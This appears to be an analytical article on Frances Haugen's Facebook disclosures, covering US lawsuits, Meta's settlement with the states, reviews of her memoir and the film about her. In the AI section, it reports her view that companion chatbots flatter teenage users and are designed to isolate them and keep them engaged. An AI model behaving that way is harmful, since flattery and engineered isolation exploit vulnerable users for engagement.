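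The United States has done less. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have made companies share data with researchers approved by the National Science Foundation. Senators introduced it in 2022 and 2023, but neither version reached a vote. The Kids Online Safety Act, which included audits and public reports, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. In June 2026 Haugen was still hoping that lawsuits would break the deadlock in Congress, as she says they did with tobacco. That precedent suggests a long wait, because Congress did not give a federal agency power over tobacco until 2009, 11 years after 46 states settled with the cigarette makers.

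Haugen also worries about badly designed rules. She told WBUR that some conservative states were passing "really extreme laws", citing Utah's removal of young people's privacy online and Montana's ban on TikTok. She even sees a danger in the DSA, which gives users the right to know when a platform removes or demotes their posts. Someone running a propaganda campaign could use those notices to train an AI system to alter each false post slightly until it passed the filters. Propagandists could always see when a post had been removed, but not when it had been demoted, so the notices do give them new information. Her example doesn't establish her conclusion that content moderation would soon stop working, but it is a good reason to prefer safety measures that don't depend on recognising what a post says.

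### The courts and the $17 billion settlement

In the United States, lawsuits have produced much more than legislation has. In March 2026, in a case mainly about the sexual exploitation of children, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put minors at risk. The jury imposed a $375 million penalty, though Haugen has given the figure as $325 million. Meta said it would appeal.

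The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a 20-year-old woman's depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, as Here & Now's *A Facebook whistleblower sees real change coming for social media accountability* reported. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". American platforms usually defend themselves with Section 230, a law that protects them from liability for what their users post. Haugen explained that the judge had let this case go ahead because it concerned the design of the products rather than any particular post.

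Haugen calculates that similar awards could exceed $1 trillion if they went to fewer than 1 percent of young Americans. Her arithmetic is correct, since $6 million for each of 167,000 people comes to about $1 trillion. But she assumes that all of them would sue, prove that an app harmed them, and receive the same punitive damages.

The largest case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, accusing it of designing features to addict children, hiding the harm and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety in testimony. Meta settled in the trial's second week, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according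 to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The $17.1 billion headline figure is a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms agree to comparable protections for young people. The minimum averages $1.21 billion a year, a little over two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The money goes to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

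The other terms are close to what Haugen had asked for. Meta must put a hard cap on children's daily use, build in pauses, restrict access at night and stop notifications during school hours. It must also hide "like" counts from teenagers. An independent auditor will check for five years whether Meta carries out these terms and whether they work, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The audit covers only the settlement and does not give the public a general right to ask how Meta's systems behave. Meta must also introduce "robust" age checks, which could resemble either the software Haugen suggested or the identity checks she opposes.

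Her documents mattered most at the beginning. Ortutay writes that the states' investigation followed newspaper reports, beginning with the Journal's in 2021, that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. By the time of the trials, the plaintiffs had internal records that Haugen never had. In *Social Media Addiction*, a February 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she said her own documents showed that Facebook valued teenagers for bringing in their siblings and parents, and worried about looking addictive. She said the court records described experiments in which changes such as stopping night-time alerts let children sleep better, and that Meta did not launch these changes because they also reduced Instagram use by 1 percent. Haugen says this is why the Los Angeles jury awarded so much. She accepts that Mosseri was technically right to deny that users are clinically addicted, and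 says scientists speak of compulsive use.

Her predictions about the lawsuits have a mixed record. In 2023 she expected a major law, or a states' lawsuit with the same effect, within two to three years of the Surgeon General's warning about social media that May. The settlement came three years and three months after the warning. In April 2026 she told Jahn, in *Meta will complain for as long as it can*, that Meta would not settle until a judge forced it to change. It settled less than five months later, without a verdict.

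Cadwalladr's claim in October 2026 that "less than nothing" had happened to hold Meta to account since 2021 is hard to defend after two jury verdicts and a settlement of this size. She has a better case if accountability means that individual executives answer for what they did. The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg could take the stand, although he had testified in Los Angeles in February. It also cut short the release of evidence, which Haugen had been looking forward to. More may come out in the next federal case brought by a school district, which the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said in May would go to trial in January 2027.

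### A more guarded company

The disclosures may also have made Meta more careful about what its researchers write down. Jason Sattizahn, who spent more than six years at the company and studied the safety of its virtual-reality products, testified to the Senate in September 2025. In his later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he said that lawyers reviewed nearly every research report he published after Haugen's disclosures and edited the results. He said lawyers also blocked some studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta, and told researchers that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

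Meta replied that its lawyers never edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. A spokesperson said the accusations by Sattizahn and five other researchers had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn answered that the six had carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about.

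The number of studies doesn't show whether lawyers changed them. Sattizahn gave his evidence under oath, with thousands of pages of documents, but he can speak directly only about his own reports. His evidence also doesn't prove that Haugen caused the change, since lawsuits over children's safety gave the company another reason to involve its lawyers. If he is right, though, a law that only makes companies hand over existing research would give them a reason to do less of it. Companies would find it harder to avoid Haugen's proposed weekly count of children online late at night, because the law would require them to collect it.

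In January 2025 Meta also announced the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States, work it used to cite in its defence, and replaced it with notes written by users. According to Raw Story's *'Doing the worst of all worlds'*, Haugen was not surprised and thought Zuckerberg was responding to the change in political climate after Donald Trump's election. She had never strongly defended the programme, whose gaps her first team at Facebook was supposed to fill. Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026) describes her as arguing that the design of the platforms is a greater danger than bad speech.

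Haugen told El País that "we may be worse off", a less certain claim than the interview's headline, *'We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents'* (Pascual, 2026). In her account, Facebook hired many safety staff in the first two years after the leak. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, dismissed its safety team and suffered no consequences, and other companies copied him. Musk's example probably mattered, but Meta also had financial reasons to cut staff, as its share price had collapsed in 2022. She gave the interview two months before the settlement, which may have helped American teenagers but does little for the countries she worried about most.

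### From social media to AI

In July 2023 Haugen thought the AI that already existed was the urgent danger. She told WBUR that people who warned of AI designing viruses or launching nuclear weapons were describing problems "almost certainly at least 20" years away. She wanted to fix social media first because current systems could already flood it with convincing propaganda. By December 2026, AI could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This rapid progress doesn't show when a catastrophe might happen, but it makes "almost certainly" hard to justify. Her argument for dealing with present harms does not depend on the 20-year estimate.

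By 2026 she was more concerned about chatbots that act as friends to teenagers. She told El País that these companions flatter their users and are designed to isolate them and keep them on the system, and she expected the next big legal fight to be about them. OpenAI faced wrongful-death claims within about three years of releasing ChatGPT, whereas by her count Instagram went almost 15 years without serious legal consequences.

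Haugen now sees support for whistleblowers as the best hope of reining in AI, according to Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). In an earlier GZERO Media interview, *Whistleblowers how to activate a new era of digital accountability*, she argued that technology will keep moving faster than governments and that insiders who speak out are the best way to narrow the gap. Those insiders would need better legal protection. The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reported that the EU would start to protect AI whistleblowers in 2026, while a similar American bill was still pending. It also reported that most insiders at the leading AI companies did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy, a position much like Haugen's at Facebook.

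## How the book was received

Reviewers of *The Power of One* mostly accepted Haugen's case against Facebook but disagreed about how much of her own life belonged in the book.

### What reviewers valued

In her Irish Times review, Karlin Lillington admired Haugen's ability to explain complicated systems. She contrasted her explanations with a March 2021 blog post by Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs. Clegg had argued that users share responsibility for what they see, comparing the feed to a dinner that one partner cooks from whatever the other brings home from the shops. The comparison is partly right, but it leaves out Facebook's power to decide how much each kind of reaction counts.

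Publishers Weekly called her diagnosis "revelatory" and mentioned that Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking employee to flag posts while Myanmar's military was spreading propaganda. Kirkus Reviews noted her estimate that Facebook's partners produced at most 50,000 fact-checks a month for three billion users, or one for every 60,000 people. It concluded that the book was a solid argument for avoiding social media. Haugen doesn't go that far, and concedes that Instagram is probably good for many children.

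Bethany McLean, a journalist known for her reporting on Enron, reviewed the book for The Washington Post. In a passage quoted by Haugen's publisher, she said that its "broader wisdom" made it worth reading and noted that the legal merits of Haugen's case were still undecided. The publisher also quotes Vanity Fair, which called the book a crash course in how recommendation algorithms and Facebook work. Publishers choose the most favorable lines, so neither quotation is good evidence of a reviewer's overall opinion.

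A. David Wunsch (2025), an emeritus professor of engineering, discussed the memoir's wider lessons in his review for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Haugen compares social media with the printing press, which spread literacy but also Martin Luther's antisemitism and false accusations of witchcraft. She concludes that suddenly changing how people get information could be catastrophic. The parallel is loose, since printing took decades to spread. Wunsch also read the book as a plea to teach engineers ethics and the humanities. A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books made a similar point, noting that Haugen's colleagues, many of them in their twenties, were acting as sociologists and political scientists without any training.

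### Complaints about the autobiography

The most common complaint was that Haugen wrote too much about herself. In *'Someone was needed'*, his review for Australian Book Review, Kieran Pender thought the first half dwelt too long on her childhood and career. Publishers Weekly complained of "meandering autobiography" about her school debate team and "stomach problems", and Kirkus found the book overlong. Pender quotes New Scientist's verdict that "history shouldn't forget Haugen, but, with regret, her book is pretty forgettable", which he considers perhaps unduly harsh.

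Wunsch, by contrast, found few personal details and wanted a longer book. The reviewers may disagree because Haugen writes a good deal about her illness, schooling and jobs but little about the people closest to her, such as her parents and her second husband.

Pender suggests that the early chapters are meant to explain why only one of Facebook's thousands of employees spoke up. This is a fair defence of the passages on Haugen's health. The "stomach problems" were coeliac disease, which damaged her nerves and put her in a wheelchair for a time, and she writes that recovering was harder than exposing Facebook. But she was not the only one to speak up. Luminate's *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight*, a 2021 statement by a foundation that supported her, names two other former Facebook employees, Sophie Zhang and Yaël Eisenstat, among the people who had raised the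 alarm. Haugen differed from them mainly in the number of documents she brought out, and her childhood does little to explain that. The complaint about the length of these chapters is therefore fair, but they still belong in the book.

Kirkus also thought that Haugen was never quite satisfied with any employer and that her grievances sometimes threatened to crowd out larger issues. According to Wunsch, she did quit Pinterest after a poor performance review, and the break-up of her team at Facebook left her angry and bitter. But she spent more than seven years at Google and went back there after business school, which suggests she could settle in a job. Her anger is a reason to be cautious about her account of particular meetings, but it matters much less to her main charges, which rest on reports that other employees wrote.

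Lillington's complaint that Haugen is too easy on Google is more convincing. Haugen does criticise the company's culture, noting that young blonde women like her rarely worked there as engineers. She had no leaked Google documents, which may explain why she made no larger accusations against it. But her argument about secrecy applies to any company that decides what billions of people see, and she had worked at Google herself.

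### Who paid for her campaign

Wunsch points out that Haugen never says who paid her lawyers or how she supported herself after leaving Facebook. Most of this information had been public since October 2021. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, which summarises a Politico report, identified Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, as a backer. In 2020 he gave $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that later provided her lawyers. His foundation, Luminate, managed her press and government relations in Europe. Her American spokesman, Bill Burton, also led public affairs at the Center for Humane Technology, which received money from Omidyar.

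Haugen answered in The New York Times a few days later. Al-Arshani reports in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says she's supporting herself with crypto she purchased* that Haugen said she took help from Omidyar's groups only for travel and similar expenses, and otherwise used her own money, including what she had made on cryptocurrency. Luminate described its support a little more broadly, as covering her team's travel, logistics and communications. Paying for communications is a larger contribution than paying for travel, because it affected how many people heard her.

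Haugen may have paid little or nothing for her lawyers. Before her case, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that several of Whistleblower Aid's lawyers worked without pay. The group also offered clients media advice, personal security and counselling, and once paid the rent of a man who had lost his job for speaking out.

Wunsch is right that the book leaves out Haugen's backers, but she was not hiding a secret patron. The dates also make it unlikely that Omidyar's money influenced what she disclosed. He gave to Whistleblower Aid in 2020, and she first answered Horwitz only near the end of that year. She had finished copying documents by May 2021, and Luminate says it decided to support her directly when she went public that October. Still, an author who asks Facebook for more openness should have written about her own backers.

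### Whether the title is right

Pender sees a paradox in the title. He agrees that one employee made a courageous choice, but argues that Haugen's disclosures had an effect, and that she came through relatively unharmed, because of the people around her. Lawyers, media advisers, journalists, politicians and campaigners helped her speak and then amplified what she said. One of her lawyers had represented the whistleblower who revealed the phone call between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky that led to Trump's first impeachment.

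Haugen also fared much better than many whistleblowers. Facebook took no legal action against her, and she says she has had other job offers in the technology industry. Pender concludes that the real lesson may be "the power of many". He wants institutions that let ordinary employees speak up without exceptional courage.

Haugen gives her helpers a good deal of credit. In an extract from the memoir, she calls Horwitz "my rock" and the best collaborator she could have had. According to Lillington, she also credits him with helping her understand which documents mattered. She writes that her journey was not that of "a mythical hero", and her planned ecosystem of accountability would need many people. The New York Journal of Books defends the title as a reply to the technology press, which celebrates lone founders such as Zuckerberg, because a single employee, and a woman, had successfully challenged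 one of them.

Haugen uses the title phrase partly to encourage her readers, asking what would happen if everyone realised "the power of one". Lillington found this side of the book a little irritating and compared it to Oprah Winfrey. Used this way, the title describes a decision that only Haugen could make. Pender explains why that decision had such a large effect. His explanation fits the facts well, since Haugen needed a reporter and lawyers to make use of her documents, but he could have added the Facebook researchers who wrote much of what she copied.

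The New York Journal of Books recommends the memoir to employees who want to learn how to photograph company documents undetected and work with a journalist. Haugen used a separate camera because she feared that Facebook could detect ordinary screenshots. But Pender notes that the book opens with a legal warning that it does not offer instructions for whistleblowing. The warning is sensible, since few readers who followed her example could count on the help she had.

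### The free-speech objection

Glenn Greenwald rejected Haugen's whole campaign in October 2021, well before the book was published, in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*. He wrote it on the day Haugen testified to British lawmakers about a bill that would punish companies for what they let users publish. Greenwald, who had reported on the secret surveillance documents that Edward Snowden leaked, regards the internet as the last place where people can dissent outside the control of states and oligarchs. He thinks campaigns against "disinformation" and "extremism" let governments and a few billionaires decide what others may say.

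Greenwald argues from his own experience that a funder can shape an organisation without giving it orders. Omidyar had financed The Intercept, the news organisation that Greenwald co-founded in 2013. Greenwald says Omidyar kept his promise never to interfere, even when Greenwald publicly attacked his political views. But in Greenwald's account, the editors depended on one man for their salaries and gradually hired and published people who would not offend him.

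This could well happen at campaign groups that depend on Omidyar's funding. The argument is less convincing about Haugen, who had her own savings and had already chosen her documents.

His fear about speech deserves more attention, although it does not fit her main proposals very well. A rule requiring people to open a link before sharing it applies equally to every opinion. Luminate also asked for rules on design rather than on particular kinds of speech. Lillington reports that Haugen herself warns about unintended consequences for free expression.

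But governments may not write the laws Haugen would prefer. The EU's Digital Services Act also covers illegal posts, and a company that fears being fined under it might remove or demote lawful posts to be safe. Greenwald's objection is therefore stronger against some of the laws she supports than against the design changes she recommends.

### *The Social Reckoning*

The memoir gained new attention in October 2026 from the film *The Social Reckoning*, directed by Aaron Sorkin, who also wrote *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founding. Mikey Madison plays Haugen, Jeremy Allen White plays Horwitz and Jeremy Strong plays Zuckerberg. Haugen's American publisher now advertises her book as the film's inspiration. Her British publisher calls her "the original Facebook whistleblower" in a new subtitle, although Sophie Zhang went public before she did.

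The film is less closely tied to the book than this marketing suggests. According to KQED's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen on Facebook's 'Social Reckoning'*, it is based on the Journal's exposé, and Connor, in *Facebook whistleblower*, describes it as a dramatisation of how the newspaper published the Facebook Files. Haugen, who worked on the film as a consultant, told Cadwalladr that it was "inspired by" her story, not "based on" it.

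Haugen says Sorkin mainly changed the timeline, compressing events and combining her disclosures with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. She actually came forward about nine months after the attack, and had stayed at the company long enough to document Facebook's part in it. Her mother objects that Sorkin cast a short brunette as her tall, blonde daughter.

In *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen’s story, not Mark Zuckerberg’s*, Hinchliffe (2026) describes a more important omission. The film concentrates on harm in the United States and leaves out Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer at the time. Haugen told Hinchliffe that Sandberg was the executive who had to deal with Myanmar and Sri Lanka, so without her the story has no natural way to show the harms abroad, which Haugen considers the most serious. Haugen was still glad that the film showed how few checks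 there are on Zuckerberg, who does not appear for at least the first half hour.

The film, *The Social Reckoning*, did poorly at the box office. It took about $8.4 million worldwide in its opening weekend and cost around $30 million to make, before marketing, according to The Washington Times (2026), citing the Associated Press and The Numbers. *The Social Network* had opened to more than $22 million. Reviews were mixed to negative. According to IndieWire, quoted in Slashdot's *'The Social Reckoning' Bombs with $5.5 Million Opening* (2026), the story lacked the urgency of the earlier film because it was less about Zuckerberg and more about Haugen's decision.

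The release renewed journalists' interest in Haugen more than in her book. KQED presented her memoir as part of an interview, and Hinchliffe mentioned it only in passing. The Belgian journalist Jean-Paul Marthoz listed it as further reading in *The Social Reckoning. Assessing its lessons for journalism* (2026). He was more interested in comparing the leak with Watergate, which brought down a president, and thought technology companies had so far escaped strict and effective rules. In 2025, Wunsch asked for a postscript on Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States, which Haugen has discussed in interviews.
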